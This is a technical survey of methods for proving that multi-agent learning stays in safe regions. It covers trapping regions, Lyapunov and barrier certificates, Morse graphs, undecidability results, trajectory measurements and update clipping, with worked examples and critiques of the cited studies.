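Many faces need far fewer pieces than the worst case, because the algorithm makes small pieces only where F is weak. Czechowski and Oliehoek acknowledge that the computation required grows exponentially, and they leave high-dimensional systems to future work. The number of samples needed for sampling also grows exponentially. With five points per direction, 20 junctions would need about 8 × 10¹⁴ samples, which would take over 40 million years at the speed of the four-junction test.

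They suggest using the structure of the system to reduce the number of samples. Suppose the 20 junctions form a ring, and each junction's reward depends only on its own timing and its two neighbours'. Checking one of a junction's faces then requires only 5 × 5 = 25 samples, because the other junctions make no difference. All 40 faces need 1,000 samples, as many as the test with four junctions. Agents that share large neural networks could also freeze most of the network and retrain only the last layer, which leaves fewer coordinates to check.

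### Faster checks and better shapes

Research on controllers for machines offers another way to reduce the computation. In *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) use interval arithmetic to bound F over a whole face at once, so a box with eight coordinates needs only 16 evaluations. For a system of two vehicles, a leader steered by a neural network and a follower, they verified a region in 0.38 seconds, allowing for small disturbances. They then shrank the region according to the same bounds, which proved that every trajectory starting in the original region converges to a smaller one inside it. However, interval bounds can be too loose to confirm that a safe region is safe.

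A designer also has to choose which box to test. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, search for a region instead. They divide the permitted set into small boxes and repeatedly discard every box from which no control input can keep the system inside the remaining ones, until there are none left to discard. The same procedure, without the choice of input, could find a forward-invariant set for a learning map, but it has to divide up the whole volume rather than just the edge. In a two-dimensional example, it took 79.5 seconds with the smallest boxes 1/1,024 of the total width, 245 seconds at 1/2,048 and 2,056 seconds at 1/4,096.

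In both works, the neural network is fixed and the coordinates are a few physical quantities, such as position and speed, rather than the weights of networks that keep training.

Boxes are also the wrong shape for some systems. Harapanahalli and colleagues tilt theirs to fit the dynamics. For the guard and the smuggler, who circle their equilibrium, a curved region works better than any box. Suppose they use softmax Q-learning and each has to choose both gates at least 20 per cent of the time. The box from 0.2 to 0.8 is a trapping region only if the exploration rate is above about 0.87. But the region

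$$p(1-p)\,q(1-q) \ge 0.04$$

lies inside that box and is a trapping region at any positive exploration rate, provided the steps are small enough. For a curved edge, the condition is that F points to the inner side everywhere on the edge. The curved region leaves out the corners of the box, so it covers fewer starting points.

Hirota measured what share of starting points certified regions cover in random two-player games, each with a target equilibrium. The table gives the average share in the target's basin of attraction, in the certified box, and in the largest region that Hirota's method certifies.

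| Actions per player | Basin | Box | Largest certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 62.6% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 13.1% | 55.4% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

The larger region allows one agent's progress towards the target to make up for the other's lack of it. With six actions, even this region contains almost none of the starting points, but every trajectory that converges to the target enters it. In games with four to six actions, trajectories typically took about 40 per cent as long to reach it as to reach the box. An operator could therefore supervise learning only until the agents enter a certified region.

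### What the proof assumes

The inequalities for a box can be checked one agent at a time, because those on agent i's faces involve only its own part of F, evaluated for all strategies that the other agents may use inside the box. A's developer could therefore prove that A stays within its limits as long as B stays within B's, and B's developer could prove the converse. Together the two proofs show that neither agent ever leaves the box, and neither developer has to reveal a learning rule to the other. Czechowski and Oliehoek suggest that a road authority could use trapping regions to approve the algorithms of automated road users in advance, and separate proofs would make this easier.

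Differences in learning speed also affect trapping regions less than they affect basins of attraction. If A learns half as fast as B, A's part of F is halved but keeps its sign, so the box remains a trapping region for small enough steps.

The proof still requires knowing each agent's learning rule, and the rule has to stay the same. If a developer changes an agent's reward or algorithm, the proof has to be repeated unless the change in F is known to be smaller than m. The margin m also covers errors in F. If every error is at most e, with e below m, the step-size bound becomes (m − e)/(L(M + e)). For the job-choosing agents' box, errors of up to 0.002 would lower the bound from about 0.08 to 0.036. Unbounded noise can eventually carry learning out of any such region.

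F must also be Lipschitz with a known constant. An agent that always picks the action that currently looks best fails this requirement, because its behaviour jumps when two actions look nearly equally good.

Finally, the proof covers only the agents present when the box was checked. In Czechowski and Oliehoek's model of two firms, the first firm's output never falls below 0.15 if the second keeps its own between 0.1 and 0.3. On the face where the first firm's output is 0.15, the lowest value of F is 0.14. Suppose a third firm enters and produces 0.3, which lowers the first firm's price by half that amount. The lowest value of F then falls by 0.15 to −0.01, so the first firm's output can drop below 0.15 even though neither of the original firms has changed how it learns.

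## Lyapunov functions, barrier certificates, Morse graphs and the limits of proof

A designer has to choose a box before proving that it is a trapping region, and the proof does not show where learning goes inside it. Other certificates avoid one or both of these limits. A Lyapunov function can prove that learning converges, a barrier certificate can prove that it never reaches an unsafe state, and a Morse graph encloses everywhere it can end up. All of them need more and more computation as the number of coordinates grows, and in some games no algorithm can always determine whether learning will reach a given set.

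### Lyapunov functions

Conley's theorem guarantees that a Lyapunov function V exists for the system as a whole, but a designer usually wants one for a single target. The designer supplies the learning rule, a target point and a candidate for V that is zero at the target and positive around it. If V can be shown to fall along every trajectory in some region around the target, learning that starts at a low enough value of V converges to the target.

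Take the two delivery robots, which choose the yard with probabilities x and y. A suitable V is the probability that they miss each other:

$$V = x(1-y) + (1-x)y, \qquad \dot V = -x(1-x)(2y-1)^2 - y(1-y)(2x-1)^2$$

Neither term of the derivative can be positive, so V never rises. V equals 1/2 whenever either robot chooses between its options with equal probability. The points with V below 1/2 therefore form two regions, one where both probabilities are above 0.5 and one where both are below. Robots that start in the upper region cannot leave it, because V would first have to rise to 1/2. Inside that region, V keeps falling until both robots always choose the yard.

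Engineers use the same argument to estimate a basin of attraction, or region of attraction, as they usually call it. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, describe the standard form, which uses the connected set around the target where V is at most ρ. If V does not rise anywhere in this set, the set is forward-invariant, and if V strictly falls, everything in the set converges to the target. The estimate can be too small. Here the upper piece is a quarter of the robots' strategy space, while the yard's true basin is half of it. A pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.2 also ends up in the yard, but its V of 0.74 is too high for this function to prove it.

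Agents that keep exploring or take finite steps often never settle exactly on the target, but V can still be bounded eventually under a weaker condition. Suppose every update that starts with V above r lowers V by at least c. Learning that starts at V₀ then reaches r within about (V₀ − r)/c updates. After that, V can exceed r only by as much as a single update can raise it. The squared distance in the example of two circling learners gave a bound of this kind. Unlike Conley's theorem, this argument also limits how long learning takes to reach r.

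### Barrier certificates

Often a designer only needs to know that learning never reaches an unsafe state. For the robots, one can show this using the region where both choose the yard at least 60 per cent of the time. On the edge x = 0.6, the replicator equation gives ẋ = 0.24(2y − 1), which is at least 0.048 because y is at least 0.6. The same holds for the other robot, and no probability can exceed 1, so the region is forward-invariant.

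Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced a method that does not require the protected region to be a box. The designer supplies the learning rule, a set of starting points, a set of unsafe points and a function B, and then checks three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every starting point.
- B is positive at every unsafe point.
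- Wherever B is zero, learning does not increase it.

If these hold, the surface B = 0 should separate everything learning can reach from everything unsafe. Nobody has to calculate a single trajectory.

Suppose a state is unsafe if the robots meet at the fire exit in more than 49 per cent of rounds. In every such state x + y is below 0.6. Let B = 1 − x − y. Under the replicator equation,

$$\dot B = (x + y - 2xy)\,B$$

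The factor in brackets is the probability that the robots miss each other, which is never negative, so if B starts below zero, it stays below zero. Every pair whose probabilities add up to more than 1 is therefore safe forever. This includes the pair at 0.9 and 0.2, which neither the box nor the Lyapunov function covered. The box provides a stronger guarantee for the pairs it covers, because neither robot's probability ever falls below 60 per cent.

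This certificate also holds for multiplicative weights with any step size γ. Each update adds 2γ(x + y − 1) to the sum of the robots' log-odds, and the log-odds sum is positive exactly when x + y is above 1. A proof about a differential equation normally needs a separate bound on the step size before it applies to a program.

Prajna and Jadbabaie state the third condition slightly too weakly. Suppose a point starts at −1 and moves right along a line at speed 1, and everything from 1 onwards is unsafe. The function B = x³ meets all three conditions, the third because its rate of change, 3x², is zero at x = 0. Yet the point enters the unsafe set. Requiring B to be strictly decreasing wherever it is zero rules out such cases. The robots' certificate does not meet this stricter condition, but the formula for its derivative proves directly that B cannot change sign.

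Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a stricter version, in which learning must not increase B anywhere. This version is sound, and it makes the search easier: any weighted average of two valid certificates is also valid, so convex optimisation applies. But it can reduce the number of starts covered. For the robots, one function that meets the stricter condition is

$$B = 0.34 - (2x-1)(2y-1) - \tfrac{2}{3}(x+y-1)^3$$

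It certifies pairs in which both robots start at 0.76 or above, but not a pair that starts at 0.6. A more complicated function would certify more pairs.

*Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) computes an upper bound on the probability that a noisy system ever reaches an unsafe state. The usual argument uses a function B, the certificate, that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. If no update raises the expected value of B, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B₀, the starting value of B. Agents that explore with a constant step size eventually leave any basin, so no useful bound of this kind can hold for them forever, but one can hold for a limited time. If each update raises the expected value of B by at most c, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T updates is at most B₀ + cT. With B₀ = 0.001 and c =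 0.000001, the bound is 2.3 per cent over 22,000 updates.

### Whether every safe system has a certificate

If a designer fails to find a barrier certificate, the system may be unsafe, or the search may have been too narrow. *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) starts with a system of four states, with arrows from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 2 to 4. The system starts in state 1, and state 4 is unsafe. A certificate is a function B that is higher at state 4 than at state 1 and never rises along an arrow. No such function exists here, because the arrows lead from 1 to 4 through 2. The search for B is a linear program, and its dual (a second linear program derived from the first) looks for a flow from the start to the unsafe state. In this example it finds the path 1, 2, 4. If the arrow between 2 and 4 pointed the other way, B could be arbitrarily high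 at 4, so a certificate would exist and there would be no flow from 1 to 4.

A finite graph like this always has either a certificate or an unsafe path. Prajna and Rantzer prove the same for differential equations on a bounded region, provided that some function strictly decreases along trajectories everywhere in the region. That condition rules out fixed points, where nothing changes, but learning in games nearly always has some. They suggest removing a small neighbourhood around each fixed point, which works if trajectories can cross the neighbourhood's edge in only one direction.

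### Finding a certificate by computer

Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general but easy if the polynomial is a sum of squares. Prajna and Jadbabaie use this to search for certificates. They write B as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, then use a standard method, semidefinite programming, to find coefficients that turn each condition into a sum of squares, if any exist. The formula for V̇ above shows what such a proof looks like. Apart from the minus signs, each term is a square multiplied by x(1 − x) or y(1 − y), which cannot be negative because x and y are probabilities.

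The method needs a polynomial learning rule. The replicator equation qualifies, but softmax Q-learning contains logarithms, so a designer would first have to change the variables or enclose the rule between polynomials. The cost depends on the size of a matrix with one row for each product of variables. For two-action agents that interact in pairs, replicator learning and a cubic B lead to an expression of degree 5, which needs all products up to degree 3:

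| Agents | Rows in the matrix |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 286 |
| 20 | 1,771 |
| 100 | 176,851 |

This grows with the cube of the number of agents, far more slowly than a grid does. But the matrix for 100 agents still has about 16 billion distinct entries, and a cubic polynomial may be too simple to certify anything useful.

A neural network can represent more complicated functions. Developers train it until it appears to meet the conditions, then run a verifier, which either proves that the conditions hold everywhere or finds a point where they fail. They can add that point to the training data and retrain the network. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) combines a quadratic function with a network and checks the result with a solver that handles the formulas exactly. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov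 Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) reports that its network certified a larger region than a sum-of-squares function did.

Verification is the bottleneck for neural barrier certificates, which *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the size of the network and the number of dimensions of the system. Its method replaces exact reasoning with linear upper and lower bounds on the network and its slope over small regions of the space, and subdivides a region where the bounds are too loose. The method can check larger networks than exact solvers can, but its bounds, like interval bounds, can still be too loose to confirm a valid certificate. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) avoids this problem for ReLU networks, a common type, by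 using a condition that holds exactly when the certificate is valid. Its algorithm can therefore also prove that a candidate certificate is invalid.

It is easier to build verifiers that handle larger networks than ones that handle more dimensions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the division into pieces by bounding higher derivatives and running on graphics processors. The method succeeds on six systems, but the paper reports that the computation still grows rapidly with dimension and can become intractable. According to Zanotta and colleagues, methods with hard guarantees typically fail beyond 20 dimensions. For learning agents, 20 dimensions means 20 agents with two actions each, or 10 agents with three.

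Zanotta and colleagues handle larger systems by giving up the hard guarantee. Their program, SCORE, looks for the highest value of V̇ in the region, because V is a valid Lyapunov function if that value is negative. It runs many randomised searches that move towards higher values, divides the results into blocks, and keeps the highest from each block. It then fits these to a distribution from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values. The program accepts V if a confidence limit for the distribution's upper end point is below zero. It did so for a system with 500 dimensions at a nominal confidence of 99.99 per cent.

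Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that this confidence level depends on assumptions nobody can check from the samples. The searches must have explored the region thoroughly, and V̇ must have isolated peaks rather than plateaus. Their formulas also suggest that the samples are unlikely to come close to the maximum value of V̇, so the end point is a long extrapolation. In 500 dimensions, near an ordinary rounded peak, halving the allowed gap from the maximum makes qualifying samples about 2²⁵⁰ times rarer.

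### Morse graphs

Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates both start from a guess about the system. A Morse graph does not. It only needs the learning map, and it reveals the attractors, cycles and unstable points together. Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *MORALS*, describe how to build one:

1. Cut the space into cells.
2. Work out where learning can take each cell after a fixed time, and draw an arrow to every cell that this image may meet.
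3. Find the groups of cells that can all reach each other along the arrows. A single cell counts as a group if it has an arrow to itself.
4. Keep only these groups, and draw an arrow from one to another if a path connects them.

For robots that both choose the yard with probability x, ten cells and a time of three units are enough. The lower half of the space gives these arrows, and the upper half mirrors it:

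| Cell | Range that its image may meet |
|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0–0.1 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 0–0.1 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 0–0.1 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0–0.2 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.1–0.6 |

Three groups remain: the cell next to 0, the cell next to 1, and the two cells that touch 0.5. Arrows lead from the middle group to both of the others, and no arrows lead out of those two. Robots that start below 0.4 therefore end up choosing the fire exit with a probability above 90 per cent, and robots that start above 0.6 end up choosing the yard with a probability above 90 per cent. The graph does not determine where robots that start between 0.4 and 0.6 end up. With 1,024 cells, this undecided range shrinks to roughly 0.499 to 0.501.

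The result is a proof if the arrows cover every move that learning can make, with some allowance for error, because all recurrent behaviour then lies inside the groups. Extra arrows don't invalidate the proof, though they can make a group larger or leave more starting points undecided. To avoid missing any arrows, Vieira and colleagues compute the images of a cell's corners and draw a ball around each one. The radius is half the cell's diameter times a Lipschitz constant for the map, so the balls cover the image of every point in the cell.

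The number of cells is the main obstacle. The table assumes 2¹⁰ cells in each dimension and a computer that processes a million cells per second.

| Dimensions | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 4 | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 10 | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

Even the example with two drones and three landing pads has a four-dimensional state space. An inspector who only wants to locate the recurrent behaviour can start with coarse cells and subdivide only those in the recurrent groups, but this helps little if the recurrent behaviour fills much of the space.

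Morse graphs compare well with other methods in low dimensions. For a pendulum with a known controller, Vieira and colleagues report that a Morse graph recovered 97 per cent of the true region of attraction from 120,000 simulated steps. A neural Lyapunov function recovered 98 per cent but needed 667 million steps, and a sum-of-squares function recovered only 3 per cent.

### Compressing the space first

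MORALS, which Vieira and colleagues built, applies Morse graphs to robots with far more dimensions. It trains one neural network to compress the robot's state to two numbers and another to predict how these numbers change, then builds the graph in two dimensions. The table shows how well it predicted which starting states would lead to success. Precision is the share of the starting states it predicted would succeed that did, and recall is the share of successful starting states that it predicted would succeed.

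| Task | Dimensions | Starts that succeed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% |
| Humanoid getting up | 67 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% |
| Three-fingered hand, pushing | 96 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% |
| Humanoid with limited speed | 67 | 50–65% | 78% | 96% |
| Three-fingered hand, lifting | 54 | 50–65% | 65% | 100% |

The pendulum result is good, because few starts succeed and MORALS identified most of them. The humanoid result is weaker than it looks. When Vieira and colleagues used three compressed dimensions instead of two, MORALS predicted success for every start and had a precision of 89 per cent, so 89 per cent of the test starts must have succeeded. If the two-dimensional test used the same mix, MORALS wrongly predicted success for roughly 80 of every 110 starts that failed. In the lifting task, its scores are the same as if it had predicted success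 for every start.

Vieira and colleagues state that MORALS does not give a conservative estimate. The graph is rigorous for the compressed model, but nothing guarantees that the model matches the robot. They also restarted every training run that found fewer than two attractors, which requires knowing in advance that there are at least two. *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to camera images. It describes the regions that MORALS computes as "a formal guarantee", but the guarantee holds only for the learned model. Images also tend to need more compressed dimensions, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

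These controllers have finished learning, but an inspector could compress a joint strategy space in the same way, using recorded runs of learning. The compression would have to preserve the small differences that determine which basin the agents are in, such as the difference between 0.49 and 0.51.

### Games that can run any program

Faster computers and better algorithms would help all these methods but cannot remove every obstacle. In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) prove that replicator learning in a two-player game can simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that has an unlimited memory tape and can run any program.

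The proof builds on a result about fluid flow by Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas. They constructed a polynomial differential equation on a sphere in 18-dimensional space whose trajectories simulate such a machine. Each input corresponds to a starting point and each output to an open set, and the trajectory from that point enters the set exactly when the machine halts with that output. Andrade and co-authors extend the equation to the space around the sphere, so that nearby trajectories approach the sphere, and shift it so that all coordinates stay positive. They then use their earlier theorem to convert the equation into replicator learning, with actions that correspond to the products of variables in the equation. Both players use the same payoff table and start with the same strategy, so their strategies stay identical.

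In 1936 Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. It follows that there is a game for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting point and target set, whether learning from that point will reach the set. An inspector wants to answer this question when the target set is the unsafe one. The proof shows that about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ actions are enough for such a game, although Andrade and colleagues expect that far fewer would do.

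They also conclude that it is undecidable in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, since this is a special case of reaching a set. That step needs more support, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. Their construction uses sets that encode a halted machine, and they do not show that these sets contain equilibria.

The theorem also covers only exact trajectories of a differential equation. Infinitely many possible tapes must correspond to points in a bounded space, so some of these points are arbitrarily close together, and the slightest noise could turn one computation into another. For multiplicative weights, Andrade and co-authors prove only that the algorithm can imitate any machine for a fixed number of steps if the step size is small enough. Because the errors grow too fast, their proof does not cover unlimited computations, and they leave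 open whether another proof could.

None of this rules out a certificate for a particular system. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, but it is easy to prove that a program that counts to ten does. Similarly, the robots' barrier certificate is a complete proof about their game, even though undecidable games exist. The theorem implies that a tool that accepts any game and never gives a wrong answer must sometimes fail to answer.

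It also follows that some safe starts have no certificate that a computer could check. If every safe start had one, we could run two programs side by side, one simulating learning ever more precisely and the other going through all possible certificates. The first would eventually detect an unsafe start, and the second would eventually find a certificate for a safe one. Together they would decide whether a given start is safe, which no algorithm can do. This is consistent with Prajna and Rantzer's theorem, which requires a function that strictly falls throughout a bounded region. Such a function forces every trajectory to leave the region eventually, so the region cannot contain a computation that runs forever.

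### Reducing the number of dimensions

For most designers, the number of dimensions is a more immediate problem than undecidability. They can sometimes reduce that number using what they know about the agents.

**Symmetry.** If all agents learn in the same way and start with the same strategy, they stay equal, and one agent's strategy describes the whole group. But real agents are never exactly equal, so a proof also has to show that small differences shrink. For the robots they do:

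$$\frac{d}{dt}(x-y) = -(1-x-y+2xy)\,(x-y)$$

The factor in brackets is the probability that the robots meet, so the difference between them shrinks whenever that probability is above zero. The difference doesn't shrink for the two drones, whose equilibrium is unstable, so a proof that considered only identical drones would describe behaviour that hardly any real pair would show. Symmetry can still save some work without this assumption, because swapping identical agents changes nothing. With four identical agents, a Morse graph needs only about 1/24 of the cells, or 46 billion instead of 1.1 trillion.

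**Large populations.** In the two-road game, a single number, the share of drivers on the first road, describes any number of drivers. If there are fast and slow learners, two numbers are enough. This mean-field description is exact only for an infinite population. If n drivers choose independently, the probability that the actual share differs from the predicted one by more than ε on a given day is at most

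$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For a difference of three percentage points, the bound is about 3 in 100 million with 10,000 drivers. With 1,000 drivers it is 33 per cent, which is nearly useless. A designer could prove that the mean-field system stays in a trapping region with a margin of three points, then use this formula to bound how often a real population exceeds the margin.

**Separate proofs.** Large systems often consist of small parts that affect only their neighbours. Zanotta and colleagues cite work that uses such sparse connections to simplify sum-of-squares programs, and neural Lyapunov functions that combine one function for each part. The basic argument is simple. Suppose each agent i has its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ, which would shrink at rate α if its neighbours were at their targets, and each neighbour j can slow this by at most βVⱼ:

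$$\dot V_i \le -\alpha V_i + \beta \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} V_j$$

The agent with the largest V has no neighbour with a larger V, so if every agent has k neighbours and kβ is below α, the largest V shrinks and all the agents converge. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, this proves convergence in a ring of any size, because each agent has two neighbours and kβ is 0.8. Each check involves only three agents, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of agents.

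If 100 agents all affect each other, the same condition requires β to be below about 0.01. Above that, the proof fails even if the system is stable, because it assumes that every neighbour's influence is as harmful as possible and that no two influences cancel out. Zanotta and colleagues conclude that hard guarantees cannot yet be obtained for large systems in which every agent affects every other.

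## When the equations are unknown

A certificate requires a formula for the learning map, or at least a bound on how fast the map changes. Neither is usually available for deep-learning agents, because the map involves thousands or billions of weights, stored experience and random sampling. Operators can still run the updates, measure the agents' trajectories, restrict their updates, and intervene when the group's behaviour changes.

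### Measuring a trajectory

In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026) estimate the long-run behaviour of learning agents from recorded runs, including the noise in those runs.

An **invariant distribution** is a noisy counterpart of an attractor. If the agents' parameters follow this distribution now, they will still follow it after the next update. To estimate it, Rudd-Jones and colleagues train the agents from several random seeds, discard the early part of each run, and count how often the parameters fall in each region. A tight cluster suggests a fixed point, and a blurred ring suggests a cycle. They summarise the spread by the Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

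For two nearby trajectories θ and θ′, the **Lyapunov exponent** λ is

$$\lambda = \lim_{h\to\infty} \frac{1}{h}\ln\frac{\lVert\theta_h-\theta'_h\rVert}{\lVert\theta_0-\theta'_0\rVert}$$

In practice, researchers look within a single run for pairs of moments when the parameters were almost the same, and measure how far apart the parameters were some updates later. In the chaotic two-road game, for example, 98.5 per cent of drivers used the first road on the fourth day and 99.1 per cent on the eighth. The day after each, the shares were 47 and 59 per cent. Averaging the growth in the gap over many such pairs gives an estimate of λ.

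A **recurrence plot** is a grid with time on both axes and a mark wherever the agents' parameters at the two times are nearly the same. If the agents repeat a cycle of 60 updates, the marks form diagonal lines 60 updates apart. Random movement produces scattered dots. The plot uses only the distances between parameter settings, so it stays two-dimensional however many weights the agents have.

They also estimate the attractor's dimension D₂ by counting the pairs of recorded points within a small distance of each other. On a loop, doubling the distance doubles the count, so D₂ is 1. At an exact fixed point, the count stays the same, so D₂ is 0.

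### What the measurements found

The experiments use four two-action games and Simple Spread, in which three agents must cover different landmarks without colliding. With small learning rates, tabular Q-learning and policy gradient (a method that adjusts action probabilities directly) stayed close to the replicator equation. Independent deep Q-networks, where each agent trains its own neural network, did not always. In Matching Pennies they cycled in growing loops, and in Chicken, where both players lose if both defect, they drifted towards defection, the opposite direction to the one the equation gives.

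The table gives averages over eight seeds.

| Game | Covariance norm | λ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.102 | about 0 | 0.44 |
| Matching Pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.15 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.553 | about 0 | 0.63 |
| Chicken | 0.118 | about 0 | 0.76 |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | about 0 | 0.44 |

Rudd-Jones and colleagues conclude that learning settles in the Prisoner's Dilemma and cycles in Matching Pennies. Their recurrence plots support this, but their estimates of λ and D₂ alone do not. Matching Pennies has a positive λ and a non-integer D₂ above 1, which are signs of chaos by their own criteria. Noise may explain these values, because it pushes neighbouring points apart as chaos does. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a λ of about zero, although their criterion for a noisy fixed point is a negative λ. Once learning has settled, the distance between two recorded moments is mostly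 noise and has no trend, so this way of estimating λ is unlikely to give a negative value.

The Simple Spread row needs particular caution because the December 2025 version of the work reports the same three values for a different game, the cooking simulation Overcooked. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the behaviour as convergence to a fixed point in that version and as a noisy cycle in the 2026 version. Two games are unlikely to agree to three decimals, so one of the rows is probably a mistake.

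The numbers also describe parameters rather than behaviour. The covariance norm of two probabilities cannot exceed 0.5, so the values for Matching Pennies and Stag Hunt must be on another scale. This matters for safety because many Q-learning agents take the action with the higher estimated value, except when they occasionally explore at random. Both estimates can change a lot without affecting the agent's choice, but when they are nearly equal, a tiny change can reverse it. An inspector should therefore apply the same measurements to the agents' action probabilities, or directly to the harm.

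The method is more informative about how settings affect learning. In Matching Pennies, agents whose exploration faded to zero converged to a fixed point. A small amount of permanent exploration produced cycles, and a larger amount made the cycles less regular. Cycling also faded as the discount factor, the weight that agents give to future rewards, approached 1. In a game without states, future rewards add the same amount to the value of both actions, so the discount factor should not affect which action is better, and an operator could easily change it without expecting any effect on stability.

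### What a finite run cannot show

If eight runs all end safely, the probability of an unsafe ending could still be as high as 31 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Lowering this limit to 1 per cent requires 299 runs that all end safely.

Rare escapes from a safe basin are even harder to detect because the recurrence plots cover only about 14,000 time steps. A Morse graph built from the same recordings could miss them too.

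Pooling the runs can also be misleading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, runs of deep Q-network agents that explored by occasionally acting at random ended at one of two fixed points. The pooled distribution has a peak at each point, and the peak's height reflects the share of runs that ended there. That share can differ greatly from the share of time a single system would spend there in the long run.

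Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on how much of each run they discard, and that they offer no formal guarantees. They suggest, but do not test, rewarding agents for a low λ to make learning more stable. The delivery robots can settle equally firmly in the yard or at the fire exit, so they could earn the same reward at either.

### Clipping updates to a certified box

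Parameters stay inside a trapping region because the learning rule points inwards at the region's edge. An operator who does not know the learning rule can still keep the parameters inside a region by moving them back whenever an update takes them out. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses this approach to retrain an agent for a new task without losing its safe behaviour in the old one.

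An engineer first labels every action in every state of the old task as safe or unsafe. An action is unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. The agent is considered safe if its most probable action is safe in every state that has an unsafe action.

The program then looks for a box around the agent's current weights in which every possible network is safe. It uses a condition on the probabilities π(a|s) with which the network chooses each action a in state s. If m actions are safe there, the condition is

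$$\sum_{a\ \text{safe}} \pi(a\mid s) > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

If the m safe actions have a total probability above m/(1 + m), the most probable action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(1 + m) and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, the total has to exceed 75 per cent. To check a whole box of weights at once, the program replaces each weight with an interval and computes bounds on the network's outputs. It makes the box as large as it can while these bounds still meet the condition.

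During retraining, any algorithm may propose an update. The program then clips each weight to its interval:

$$\theta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\hat\theta,\ \theta_0-\alpha,\ \theta_0+\alpha\right)$$

Here θ̂ is the proposed value, θ₀ the original weight and α the permitted change. The weights can never leave the box, whatever the learning rule, step size or noise, so the proof only has to cover the behaviour of the networks in the box and doesn't need to model how they learn.

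Anisimov and colleagues tested this in Frozen Lake, a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained ten agents on one layout and retrained them on another. They compared clipping with unrestricted retraining and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. With all three methods, the agents solved the new layout every time. The table shows how they then performed on the original layout.

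| Retraining method | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe journeys | Average reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| Clipping to the box | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

The first row shows why the share of safe choices can be a poor measure. An agent that makes the wrong choice in a single state fails on every journey that passes through it.

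Keeping the agents safe did not always preserve their performance. In a second grid world, where agents collect apples and avoid poisoned ones, the clipped agents' reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted retraining. The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a good policy for either task.

The guarantee has four assumptions: the states and actions are finite, every critical state has a safe action, the original agent already meets the condition with some margin, and the deployed agent always takes its most probable action. The last assumption seriously restricts agents that keep learning, because they usually need to explore. If a state has three safe actions, the unsafe one may still have a probability of almost 25 per cent, so an agent that samples its actions could take it often. The certificate also covers only the old task, so the agent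 can fall into new holes while it learns the new layout.

### Whether agents remember their constraints

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested eight algorithms on simulated robots under weaker constraints, which only had to hold on average. A running robot and a four-legged robot had to stay below a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. A robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. The researchers measured the arm's safety by adding up how far the mug tilted.

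| Algorithm | Method | Arm's success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores safety | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | Limits expected cost | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | Subtracts cost from reward and protects old weights | 14% | 25,014 |
| CPPO-PID | Adjusts the penalty for cost automatically | 1% | 18,057 |

The rule about the mug never changed, but CPO's violations rose sharply when the task switched from the tap to the button. They rose again when the arm returned to the button, although it had already learned that task. Safe EWC had no such spikes, but it usually failed to complete the task. An arm that barely moves spills very little, so Safe EWC's low level of violations is weak evidence that it retained the constraint.

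The compromise was better for the running robot. Safe EWC had a total cost of 393, compared with 496 for CPO and 7,368 for PPO. It also earned slightly more reward than CPO and forgot less when the robot returned to an earlier condition. Coursey and colleagues conclude that none of the eight algorithms solves the problem.

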